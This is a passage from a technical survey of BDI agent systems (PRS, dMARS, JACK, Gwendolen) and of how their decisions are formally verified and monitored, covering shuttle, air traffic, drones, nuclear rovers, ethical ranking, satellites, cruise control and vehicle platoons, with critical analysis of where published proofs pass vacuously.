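In 1995, OASIS was in what Rao and Georgeff call parallel evaluation trials, with live data from Sydney's radar. In a parallel trial, a new system runs beside the existing one, which continues to do the work. Such a trial shows that the program can cope with real traffic and gaps in the data. Rao and Georgeff do not report how often the controllers agreed with OASIS, how much delay it would have saved or what mistakes it made. Their paper is good evidence that OASIS reached a serious trial, but not that it entered service or improved the flow of traffic.

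### Simulated pilots and a claim about productivity

BDI agents were easier to put into regular use in simulation, where a bad decision endangers nobody. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation used agents written in dMARS, the successor to PRS, as the pilots in an air-combat simulation called SWARMM (Smart Whole Air Mission Model). The agents chose tactics, while conventional software calculated how the aircraft, radars and weapons behaved. Defence analysts set up the scenarios and interpreted the results. They used SWARMM to study tactics, but its agents never controlled a real aircraft.

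A simulated pilot also has to meet a different standard from a shuttle agent. Analysts want it to behave as a human pilot would, even when a human pilot would choose poorly, so a proof that it always picks a safe action could count against it. It is more useful to check whether experienced pilots recognise its behaviour as human, which is a matter of judgement that model checking cannot settle.

Rao and Georgeff report that BDI programming made an air-combat simulation much faster to change. Changing the simulated pilots' tactics took two months when their reasoning was written as rules in FORTRAN, a conventional programming language, and less than a day after plans replaced those rules. Rao and Georgeff do not name SWARMM, and the work they cite for the figure dates from 1992, so the figure may describe an earlier program.

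The figure comes from the developers and covers only one project. Rao and Georgeff both worked at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, which developed dMARS, and Rao co-wrote the 1992 work. They do not give the number or size of the changes compared, or say whether the two months included testing. They also credit BDI languages with letting users write down their own knowledge without mastering low-level programming. Part of the saving may therefore have come from analysts no longer having to wait for a programmer, which another readable language might also have achieved. Plans plausibly made tactics much easier to change, but other projects should not expect a sixtyfold gain.

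Rao and Georgeff add that programmers can introduce new plans without modifying the existing ones. A new plan can still change what the existing plans achieve, even though their text stays the same. In the shuttle program, the plan for checking sensors and the plan for answering requests did not refer to each other, yet Georgeff and Ingrand had to control the order in which they ran. In a simulation, a programmer can make a change in an afternoon and look for odd behaviour in the next run. If people's safety depended on the agent, someone would have to recheck the whole plan library after each change, and the developers' figure does not include that work.

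### JACK and unmanned aircraft

*An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control*, by PRS developers Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao (1992), also lists "system control for a surveillance aircraft" among the system's applications, alongside mobile robots and air traffic management. The listing alone does not establish whether the agent ever flew.

There is better evidence of a flight for JACK, the commercial system that adds BDI constructs to Java. In 2004, its developer, Agent Oriented Software, and another Australian company, Codarra Advanced Systems, announced that a JACK agent had flown aboard a small unmanned aircraft called the Avatar. The agent made mission decisions, such as where to go next, while a conventional autopilot kept the aircraft flying. Later research on unmanned aircraft, including the Liverpool work examined in a later section, uses much the same division.

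The companies had a commercial interest in announcing a success. Their announcement is reasonable evidence that the flight took place, but weak evidence of how many situations the agent could handle. The flight was also a test, not operational service. Defence researchers in Australia and Britain have also used JACK agents to represent human decision-makers in military simulations, the same kind of role that the pilots had in SWARMM.

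### How the developers checked these systems

None of the developers' papers on the shuttle program or OASIS reports a formal verification of the agents' choices. The shuttle program came closest, with the mathematical limit derived in the previous section on how long PRS takes to notice an event. Ingrand and Georgeff argued for that limit by hand from the interpreter's design, without using a tool to search the program's executions. They found that basic actions of up to one second were satisfactory for the shuttle, but warned that other applications might need shorter ones.

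To limit response time as well, the programmer has to ensure that every decision procedure finishes within a known time, or write a metalevel plan that can interrupt slow ones. In the shuttle program, metalevel plans ran the most important procedures first. This makes urgent responses as quick as possible but does not show that they are correct. To judge correctness, the developers relied on the simulated faults and the opinion of mission controllers.

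The evidence for OASIS was the trial at Sydney. Rao and Georgeff say they had already published a method for verifying some behaviours of BDI agents by model checking, but they do not report using it on OASIS. There appears to be no published proof of the agents' choices for SWARMM or the JACK flight. JACK also appears to lack a complete formal semantics, which anyone attempting such a proof would first have had to write.

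People or other software also limited the harm these agents' mistakes could do. An astronaut could decline to move a switch, a flow controller could ignore a directive and an analyst could discard a simulation run. The Avatar's autopilot controlled the flight itself, although it would presumably still have flown to a badly chosen destination. As designers remove these human checks, the outcome depends more on the agent's choices.

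### Robots in nuclear sites

Researchers designing robots for places that people cannot safely enter have planned for verification from the start. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) design a robot around a BDI agent that makes all the high-level decisions, and restrict neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. Luckcuck had earlier worked with staff of the United Kingdom's nuclear regulator on principles for such robots, including that autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible.

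One example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. It takes a radiation reading at each waypoint, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. The agent chooses where the rover goes next. People write the agent's plans beforehand, receive the rover's readings and investigate anything unusual. All the rover's information passes through the agent and a second component, the explainer, which records why the agent selected each plan.

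The explainer can answer two kinds of question, about why the rover did something and why it cannot do something. If the rover is on its way to waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead, the operator can ask why, and the explainer can cite the sensor reading, the belief it produced and the rule against collisions. An inspector can ask why the rover cannot go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The explainer has the agent try out the instruction without moving, and reports which rule blocked the instruction.

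Such a trial usefully tests one instruction in one situation. The agent might refuse the waypoint now and accept it later, after a faulty update to its map. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that if the agent is written in Gwendolen, AJPF can check its decisions exhaustively before the rover is deployed. However, trying out instructions without acting on them would probably require changing the agent's reasoning cycle, and a proof about the original interpreter would not automatically cover the modified one.

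Luckcuck and colleagues suggest checking, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. As with any achieve goal, the proof would have to assume that the rover can get there, because an obstacle might permanently block the way to waypoint B. The property could instead specify what the rover should do when the way is blocked.

The rover is also less developed than the systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Luckcuck and colleagues call their work a vision paper and leave the implementation to the future, so they report no trial and no count of plans or facts. The paper does outline a way to reach a proof about the rover's decisions. The shuttle program, which had over 100 plans, had no such proof.

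## Turning a requirement into a property of the agent's choices

Suppose the operators of the nuclear rover require it never to enter an area of high radiation. Taken literally, the requirement is about where the rover is, so a proof would need a model of the wheels, the floor, the radiation and every way the sensors can be wrong. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues avoid this by proving a property of the agent's beliefs and choices instead.

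### From the world to the agent's beliefs

Dennis and colleagues replace □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with □B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening). They also replace ◇good (something good eventually happens) with ◇B good.

The replacement makes the search much smaller. To check the literal formula, an engineer would typically model the machine and its surroundings as a hybrid automaton, a set of states, each with equations that describe how quantities such as position and speed change. The checker must compute the range of values each quantity can reach in each state. That range depends on the earlier states, so the engineer usually cannot check the decision-making separately. The tools also scale badly with the number of discrete states.

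An agent seldom needs the exact quantities. Fisher and colleagues point out that it usually relies on the control system to report when a value has crossed a threshold, which is a yes-or-no fact. If the rover's agent receives ten such facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, however complicated the building is.

Fisher and colleagues also give a formula about what the agent chooses:

B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬I φ

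If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ. AJPF cannot check this formula as written, because in its published syntax B applies to a single fact, with no "not", "eventually" or implication inside it. The programmer therefore has to make the agent store its verdict as a belief, such as unsafe(r) for a route r, and check for every route

□(B unsafe(r) → ¬I take(r)).

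This version also avoids a timing problem. The original formula has no □ in front, so it covers only the agent's initial beliefs. Under that formula, an agent that initially believed a route was dangerous could never take it, even after learning that the danger had passed.

The rover can satisfy the formula even when its beliefs are false. If the radiation detector fails, the rover can drive into the radiation, like the drone with the stuck battery gauge. If the detector raises a false alarm, the rover refuses a safe route and may never finish its patrol. Fisher and colleagues call an agent "innocent" if it causes danger because its beliefs were inaccurate, and they consider it most important to rule out an agent that knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway. But ruling out such an agent is not enough for the operators to predict how often the rover will enter high radiation, because that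 also depends on how often the detector fails.

### One requirement for a rescue robot

Dennis and colleagues' search-and-rescue robot is a simple example of how a requirement written in English becomes a formula. The robot explores a grid of nine squares. It moves to an unchecked square, marks it as empty if its sensors detect nobody, and continues until it sees a survivor or runs out of squares. When it finds a survivor, it sends the location to a second robot, which lifts the rubble. Suppose the requirement is "If the searching robot finds a survivor, it must call the lifting robot."

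The person writing the property first has to choose the predicates, the basic facts that the formula mentions. "Finds" could mean that a survivor is in the robot's square, that the sensors report one, or that the robot believes one is there. A property of the agent's choices has to use the third meaning, the belief human(x,y), where x and y identify the square. "Call" means sending a message, which has to include the square so that the lifting robot can go there.

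The next choice is the operator for the response. G would only require the robot to have the goal of calling, and I would only require it to have selected a plan for doing so. A robot could satisfy either without ever sending the message. B would require a record that the robot has sent it. Dennis and colleagues take this option, and report that their robot satisfies

□(B found → ◇B sent(lifter, human(X,Y))),

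where X and Y can be any square. Since the requirement is about doing something, A fits it better:

□(B human(x,y) → ◇A send(lifter, human(x,y))).

AJPF's property language has no variables, so the checker needs nine copies of this formula, one for each square.

The writer can then test both formulas on short cases where the right verdict is obvious.

| What the robot does | Right verdict | Belief formula | Action formula |
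|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a survivor and sends the right square | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Searches every square and sees nobody | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sees a survivor and records a message that it never sent | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Sees a survivor and sends the wrong square | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Sees a survivor, searches the other squares, then sends the right square | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Misses a survivor because of a faulty sensor | Fail, though the agent chose correctly | Pass | Pass |

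No formula about the agent's choices can catch the faulty sensor. But a better formula can catch the robot that finishes its search before calling for help, which passes because "eventually" allows any delay. "Until" can forbid the robot from going anywhere else first:

□((B human(x,y) ∧ ¬B sent(lifter, human(x,y))) → (¬A move_elsewhere U A send(lifter, human(x,y))))

¬A move_elsewhere is shorthand for eight conditions, each ruling out a move to one of the other squares. It must not rule out every move, because in AJPF, A p stays true until another action changes the environment. When the robot first sees the survivor, its move into that square still counts as its latest action, so a robot that behaved correctly would fail if all moves were banned. The condition ¬B sent allows a robot to report one survivor and then look for another. Without it, the robot would fail as soon as it moved on,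 if it still believed the first survivor was there.

For the lifting robot, an intention is the right choice. It keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the survivor is clear, which may never happen, so nobody can prove that it eventually believes the survivor is free. Dennis and colleagues prove instead that

B human(x,y) → ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human)).

The second alternative covers a robot that already believes the survivor is free and so has no reason to form the intention.

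Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating formulas back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. This helps, but test cases are still needed because formulas with different meanings can have very similar translations.

### Errors that pass the checker

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a property can pass because its condition never arises. Dennis and colleagues guard against one cause of this, a check that supplies no sensor reports. The robot's belief that it sees a human comes only from its sensors, so such a check would never reach a case in which the robot holds that belief.

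A mismatched name can have the same effect. The paper's property that the robot leaves only after finding someone or deciding that the area is empty uses the belief can_leave, but the printed plans call it leave. Although one name was probably simplified for print, anyone who checked the printed formula against the printed plans would get a meaningless pass. A simple safeguard is to also check □¬B can_leave, which should fail with a counterexample in which the robot comes to believe can_leave.

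Brackets cause trouble too. Compare these two formulas:

- □¬B human → ◇B at(x,y)
- □(¬B human → ◇B at(x,y))

The first formula requires a robot that never sees a human to eventually believe it has reached the square. The second requires that whenever the robot does not see a human, it reaches the square at that moment or later. A robot that finds a survivor early and stops would violate the second formula for the squares it had not visited. Dennis and colleagues print both formulas as if they were the same property. Their English description matches the first, which is presumably the one they verified.

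Both versions also concern the robot's beliefs rather than its actions. The printed plans add the belief at(x,y) before executing move_to(x,y), so a robot with a dead motor would believe that it had visited every square. Dennis and colleagues derive a claim about the world from the first formula: if the sensors and motors work and the survivor stays still, the robot eventually finds the survivor. If it did not, it would visit every square, including the survivor's, where its working sensors would detect them.

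However, their definition of working motors requires the robot to believe it is in a square exactly when it is there. The printed plans break this assumption during every move, so on a strict reading the theorem is another implication whose condition is never met. They could repair the argument by assuming only that the robot eventually reaches any square it believes it is in.

Deadlines are harder to repair, because AJPF's property language has no clock. The "until" formula rules out a detour but allows the robot to sit still for an hour before it sends the message. A programmer could add a timer that gives the agent the belief deadline_passed, and require the robot to send the message before the agent has that belief. If the checker let the timer go off at any moment, no robot could satisfy this requirement, so the proof would need an assumption about how many reasoning cycles fit into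 the time allowed.

The alternative is to check deadlines while the agent runs. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) proposes rules that require a condition to hold during a given time interval and can specify a repair if it does not. The agent tests these rules at a frequency the designer chooses. Unlike a proof, which would exclude a late call before the rescue, such a rule detects one only when it happens.

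### When every option breaks a requirement

Some requirements conflict. If an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, every route may endanger something, in which case no agent can satisfy "never endanger anything". *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that developers often classify each choice as ethical or unethical. These labels do not help an agent choose when all its options are unethical.

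In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues have the agent rank its options instead. They extended Gwendolen into a language called Ethan, where the programmer ranks ethical concerns by how bad it is to violate them, separately for each phase of flight. The agent normally uses its ordinary plans, which they assume to be ethical. If it runs out of applicable plans, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it might violate.

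The agent then compares the plans, starting with the most serious concerns. A plan with fewer violations at that rank wins, and if two plans tie, the agent compares them at the next rank down. In the brake-failure scenario, a crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed to the right of the runway. The planner offers three routes:

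| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank (4 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a crewed aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, even though that route puts two concerns at risk and going straight puts only one. The ranking doesn't account for probability or degree, so the agent would choose certain damage to the lights over a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the person.

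In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on. Hitting the aircraft ranks as worse than hitting an object, and both rank as worse than breaking either of two rules of the air, so the agent may break a rule to avoid a collision.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a third scenario, an emergency landing. The possible landing sites are an empty field, a field containing people, a field with overhead power lines and an empty public road. The checker covered every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

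According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), model checking established that an Ethan agent selected a plan that violated a principle only when all the other options were worse. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) adds the qualification "to the best of its beliefs", which matters because the agent relies on the planner's labels. For the original scenarios, the developers wrote a stand-in planner by hand. If a real planner overlooked the people in a field, the agent could land among them without violating the verified property.

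*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that can rescue people. The robot crosses a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, while two simulated humans may walk towards the hole. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine simulates every available action. It keeps the actions that do the least harm to humans and, among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot.

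They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. They did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never believes that this human has fallen in. The result held for both humans, which was unexpected because the robot might have to choose between them. The robot always moved first to a far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second, so the property's condition was never met for that human. The property therefore doesn't show how likely the second human is to fall in, which a separate calculation with a probabilistic model checker put at 72%.

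They also tested the engine alone on four abstract actions, each with any mix of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 combinations. The engine never selected an action that would leave a human in the hole unless every other action would do the same.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the approach to physical robots. Their ethical component can propose a rescue as well as reject a harmful action. It ranks tasks by Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. They chose these laws as a familiar test case and do not claim they are an adequate ethical code. When the robot had two or three tasks to choose from, the checker confirmed that it broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

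### Whether the ranking is right

These proofs establish that the agent follows its ranking, but an agent with a bad ranking could pass the same check. A slip in the Ethan paper shows how easily this could happen. The printed program for the brake failure reverses the text's numbering of the concerns, with 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft and 4 for damaging the agent's own. If the agent used those numbers under the paper's rule that lower ones are less serious, it would drive straight at the other aircraft, and the checker would correctly confirm that it had followed its ranking. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the error is probably only in the printed version.

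Dennis and Fisher accept the objection. They write that the check against Asimov's laws did not establish whether the ranking matched the values of the people concerned. They also use the example of a smart home they helped to program to argue that having those people approve the ranking is not enough.

The home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out in the dark. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits an action with bad consequences only if the good consequences outweigh the bad ones and the bad ones are not the means of achieving the good ones. The programmers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a value of +10. The total of +9 was acceptable. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, so the bad consequence was the means to the good one,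 and the home would not evacuate them.

Each value and rule looks reasonable, so the people approving the design could easily have missed the problem. The system's developers could not agree on how to resolve it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that this bad consequence is no longer a step towards the evacuation.

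They answer the objection by also checking a second kind of property, about scenarios where people agree on the right choice. For example, one property is that the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. In the brake-failure scenario, checking that the aircraft never continues straight on when it can turn left would catch the reversed numbers. This is a good partial answer, because people can often judge a specific case more reliably than an abstract ranking. But it does not settle dilemmas on which people disagree, and an agent that passes every listed scenario may still choose badly in one nobody thought of.

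The objection still applies if another kind of rule replaces the ranking. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify an unmanned aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour. Someone still has to decide which actions belong in each class.

Dennis and Fisher also consider agents that learn their users' values after deployment, so nobody can approve the ranking in advance. They suggest that such an agent could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any preference that conflicts with them.

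## Modelling the agent's inputs and joining its proof to the rest of the machine

An agent's beliefs come largely from its sensors, but no sensors are running while a model checker examines the agent. The engineer replaces them with an environment model that specifies which percepts can arrive and when. If the model leaves out something that happens in reality, the agent may fail in a situation that the checker never examined.

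### Separating the agent from its sensors and controllers

A satellite's thruster produces a stream of readings for current, voltage and fuel pressure. The agent only needs to know whether the thruster is broken. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems*, therefore divide the satellite's software into four parts:

- The physical engine contains the feedback controllers, which keep the satellite on course, and reads the sensors.
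- The continuous engine does numerical work, such as calculating a path to a new position.
- The reasoning engine is the BDI agent.
- The abstraction engine translates between the agent and the other two parts.

If the fuel pressure drops because a line has ruptured, the abstraction engine gives the agent the belief broken(x), where x identifies the thruster. When the agent decides to change the fuel line, the abstraction engine turns that decision into a sequence of valve and switch settings.

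All sensor information reaches the agent through the abstraction engine, so Dennis and colleagues could list the possible percepts by reading the engine's code. For a satellite in low Earth orbit, they found four kinds: the satellite is close to a position, a thruster is broken, a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and a path to a position is ready. They listed the possible messages by reading the code of the agents that send them. This list excludes corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. They compiled both lists by hand and hope to automate the work so that nobody overlooks an input.

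### Supplying every combination of percepts

Dennis and colleagues also wrote an agent for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at the speed limit but a safe distance behind the car in front. In the single-lane version, the agent has four possible percepts: safe, at_speed_limit, driver_accelerates and driver_brakes. These make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The environment model picks a combination at random, and the checker follows every possible pick. A later section examines how much harder checking becomes with more percepts.

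With these inputs, the checker confirmed that

□(A accelerate → B safe),

meaning that the car accelerates only when the agent believes the distance is safe.

An environment model is an over-approximation if it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If a proof using such a model shows that the agent never accelerates unsafely, the result also holds for the real car, because the checker examined every execution that can really happen.

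The same argument applies to any property that must hold on every execution, but it is most useful for "never" properties. An "eventually" property tends to fail under open inputs. For example, nobody can prove that the car eventually reaches the speed limit, because in one permitted execution the percept "safe" never arrives.

An over-approximation can also produce false alarms, which are counterexamples that could not happen in reality. Four of the 16 combinations include both driver_brakes and driver_accelerates, which would mean the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. A counterexample that depends on one of these combinations may still be real, because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a faulty sensor could report both.

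The engineer can remove combinations of inputs that seem impossible. If one of them can happen after all, the environment model is an under-approximation, and a successful check does not cover the missing cases. Dennis and colleagues had to accept this limit in one satellite check, where they allowed the x thruster to break but not the y or z thruster, because including all three made the check too large. The result therefore does not cover a satellite with two broken thrusters, and they list the inputs they used so that readers can see this.

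Restrictions on timing are harder to notice. In the satellite checks, percepts change only when the agent acts, because Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time. Their cruise-control agent runs on the same architecture. To move left, it checks that it believes safe_left, locks the intention, clears an old record and then issues the command to change lane. In traffic, another car could move into the left lane after the check but before the command. If the cruise-control checks used the same timing rule, the checker never examined that case.

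### A satellite proof, step by step

Suppose a satellite has to take the middle position in a line of satellites. The desired result is ◇B maintaining(middle), meaning that the agent eventually believes it is holding that position. This fails under open inputs, because the continuous engine might never return a path. Dennis and colleagues therefore add two assumptions:

- Planning succeeds: □(A query(get_close_to(middle, P)) → ◇B have_plan(middle, plan)). Whenever the agent asks for a path, it eventually believes it has one.
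- Execution succeeds: □(A execute(plan) → ◇B in_position(middle)). Whenever the agent orders the satellite to follow the path, it eventually believes it has arrived.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The model checker confirms that if both assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining the middle position.
2. Control engineers show by mathematical analysis or testing that the path calculations and the controllers satisfy the assumptions.
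3. A separate analysis of the sensors shows that when the agent believes it is in the middle, it really is.
4. Simple deduction combines the results: the satellite reaches the middle.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a proof about one component assumes that the others behave in a certain way, and separate proofs show that they do. Dennis and colleagues carried out the first step and explained how the rest would follow. Their checks also uncovered faults that simulation and physical tests had missed. For example, they had to add plans for a thruster that reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it.

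The same reasoning extends to several satellites. The leader's proof assumes that each follower given a position eventually reports that it is holding that position. The follower's proof shows that the follower sends this report if its planning and controllers work. The two results can be combined if messages always arrive.

However, the satellite assumptions are not purely about the world. The belief in_position is not among the percepts that Dennis and colleagues list, so the agent has to infer it from the percept that it is close to the position. Suppose a programming error made the agent ignore that percept. The assumption that execution succeeds would then be false, and the implication would pass even though the agent was at fault. AJPF's property language has an operator P for percepts, so a safer assumption would be

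□(A execute(plan) → ◇P close_to(middle)).

The same weakness affects the thruster check's assumption that a broken thruster never leads the agent to believe it has aborted the manoeuvre because of thruster failure. Aborting is the agent's own decision, so an agent that needlessly aborted after every repairable fault would make the assumption false and therefore pass the check.

### Joining the cruise-control agent to a proof about braking

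For the cruise-control agent, a proof about the physical machine already existed. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix programs with continuous motion, to show that cars do not collide if each follows a certain control rule. Under this rule, a car may choose any acceleration within its limits while it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Otherwise it must brake, unless it has already stopped.

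The distance is safe if the following car could accelerate as hard as possible for its reaction time, then brake gently, and still stop behind a leading car that braked as hard as possible. Let x be position and v speed, with subscripts f for the follower and l for the leader. Let ε be the reaction time, A the greatest acceleration, b the gentlest permitted braking and B the hardest. The equations of motion give

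x_f + v_f ε + ½Aε² + (v_f + Aε)²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B.

Dennis and colleagues do not repeat this analysis. They assume that other software calculates the percept *safe* correctly, and check that their agent obeys the rule even though it also has goals and, in a second version, follows the British convention of overtaking on the right.

The single-lane property covers only part of the rule. The proof shows that the car never accelerates unless it believes it is safe, but a car that kept a constant speed while dangerously close would also satisfy the property. The agent has a plan for braking when it is no longer safe, so a second check, that the car brakes in that situation, might well succeed.

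The agent also has to react within ε, which AJPF cannot check because it has no clock. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The required gap is about 55 metres if the car reacts within half a second, but about 77 metres if it takes a full second. If the software calculates safe for half a second but the agent takes a full second, the proof that the cars will not collide no longer applies.

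### Vehicle platoons

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) used a second model checker to handle time. In a platoon, a professional drives the first vehicle and the others follow under automatic control. Each follower has a Gwendolen agent that decides when to join or leave. Kamali and colleagues tried their system in a driving simulator and on outdoor rovers.

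To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle behind the intended place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and sends its agreement once the gap is there. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand. The agent then turns on automatic speed control, followed by automatic steering once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one ahead.

AJPF was too slow to check the whole platoon, so Kamali and colleagues divided the work between AJPF and Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks).

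| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | The actual code of a follower's agent | A hand-built model of a leader and three followers |
| What stood in for the rest | Percepts and messages in any combination, without timing | Timed models of the vehicles and their communication |
| Example of a result | Without the leader's agreement, the agent never starts a lane change | The leader agrees only after the gap has opened |
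| Time taken | About 12 hours | Less than 3 seconds |

Together, the two example results imply that the agent never starts a lane change before there is a gap, which neither check could establish alone.

Kamali and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies this combination. For two vehicles, let V₁ and V₂ be the vehicles' physical behaviour, A₁ and A₂ their agents, and C the communication between them. A prime marks a simplified version, ∥ means "running together with", and ⊨ means "satisfies". If

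- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ,
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ,

then the full system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ satisfies both φₐ, the properties of individual agents, and φₜ, the timing properties. The simplified vehicles and communication have to be over-approximations. For example, "a message arrives within three seconds" becomes "a message eventually arrives", which allows more executions. The simplified agents have to produce the same outputs at the same times as the real ones. The theorem also requires every property to be about either beliefs or time, so it cannot cover a requirement that an agent form a belief within five seconds.

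Kamali and colleagues built the simplified agents by hand, then extracted formulas describing their behaviour and checked these against the real code. These checks are useful evidence that the simplified agents match the code, but they do not prove that the two behave identically.

A vehicle must start changing lane only after it receives agreement. Kamali and colleagues print a formula for this requirement and then a weaker version, which says that if agreement never arrives, the vehicle never starts changing lane. A vehicle that changed lane first and received agreement later would satisfy the weaker version. They say they print the other properties in the weaker form for brevity, so it is unclear which version of each they checked.

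The timing figures are also inconsistent. Changing lane takes 20 ± 5 seconds, while adjusting the spacing and approaching the vehicle ahead each take 10 ± 5. Joining involves one lane change, one approach and two spacing adjustments, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds, but the verified bounds are 50 to 90. Those bounds would be right if a lane change took 25 ± 5 seconds and each of the other steps took 15 ± 5, so one set of numbers is probably a misprint. Anyone relying on the result would have to inspect the Uppaal model.

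The verified agent also has no procedure for handling slow or lost communication. Kamali and colleagues wanted the agent to keep the platoon safe during short delays and dissolve it during long ones, but AJPF could not verify any property once they added these procedures. The proof therefore covers a simpler agent than a road vehicle would need.

### Watching the assumptions during operation

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that developers cannot confirm assumptions about a system's environment until they know where the system will run. It proposes a runtime monitor, a program that checks the assumptions while the system runs and raises an alarm if one fails.

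*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses one description of the environment for both the proof and the monitor. The description is a trace expression, a formula that specifies which sequences of events are allowed. AJPF checks the agent against those sequences, and if the agent passes, a monitor compares the real events with the same expression. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) published examples with the paper, including two cruise-control agents.

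Suppose the expression excludes inputs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. AJPF can then skip those combinations, which makes the check smaller. If a faulty pedal sensor later reports both, the monitor raises an alarm. The checker may still miss a failure because of the restriction, but the car can detect that it has left the conditions the proof covered.

An alarm can go off while the agent is still behaving safely. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), a system verified with Uppaal remained safe in a wider range of environments than its assumptions covered. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore recommends that an alarm trigger further reasoning about whether the system is currently safe. Depending on the result, the system could carry on, stop or hand control to a person.

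Knowing which assumption failed gives a robot a starting point for recovery. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that tests each assumption separately. One assumption is that an obstacle on a walkway will still be there at the next step. If the obstacle moves, the monitor identifies this assumption as the false one.

Engineers can also calculate what to monitor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method for systems that use a neural network for perception. The method computes the weakest assumption about the network, which permits every sequence of outputs that lets the rest of the system meet its requirement. A monitor that enforces this assumption restricts the network no more than necessary.

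Monitors usually assume complete information, as *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) notes, but faulty sensors may not supply it. The drone's stuck battery gauge from the first section would appear normal to a monitor that received only its readings. The monitor's code can also be wrong. Sokolsky and colleagues add a second proof, showing that an alarm corresponds to a violated assumption, because the software that delivers inputs may change their format.

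No monitor can detect the failure of an assumption that something "eventually" happens, because it might still happen later. Both satellite assumptions above are of this kind, so to monitor them an engineer would have to replace them with deadlines, such as a maximum time for reaching the position, and show that the proof still works.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a verified agent as a safety monitor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Unverified navigation software drives the robot. The Gwendolen agent has a single plan. When it gains the belief too_close, it issues a stop command and adds the belief stopped. A separate program, the interceptor, then replaces the navigation software's velocity commands with zero.

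AJPF checked the property □(B too_close → ◇B stopped), which means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. A separate proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, showed that a model of the interceptor outputs zero velocity after a stop request. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time an obstacle was moved into its path.

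The tests are stronger evidence than the agent proof. The requirement is to stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, but the formula only requires stopping "eventually", a limitation that Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also adds the belief `stopped` itself, whether or not the wheels have stopped. The printed environment model can supply the percept `stopped` but never `too_close`, so the formula's condition never arises, and the formula would hold even if the agent had no plan. The printed code is an extract, and the full version may supply `too_close`.

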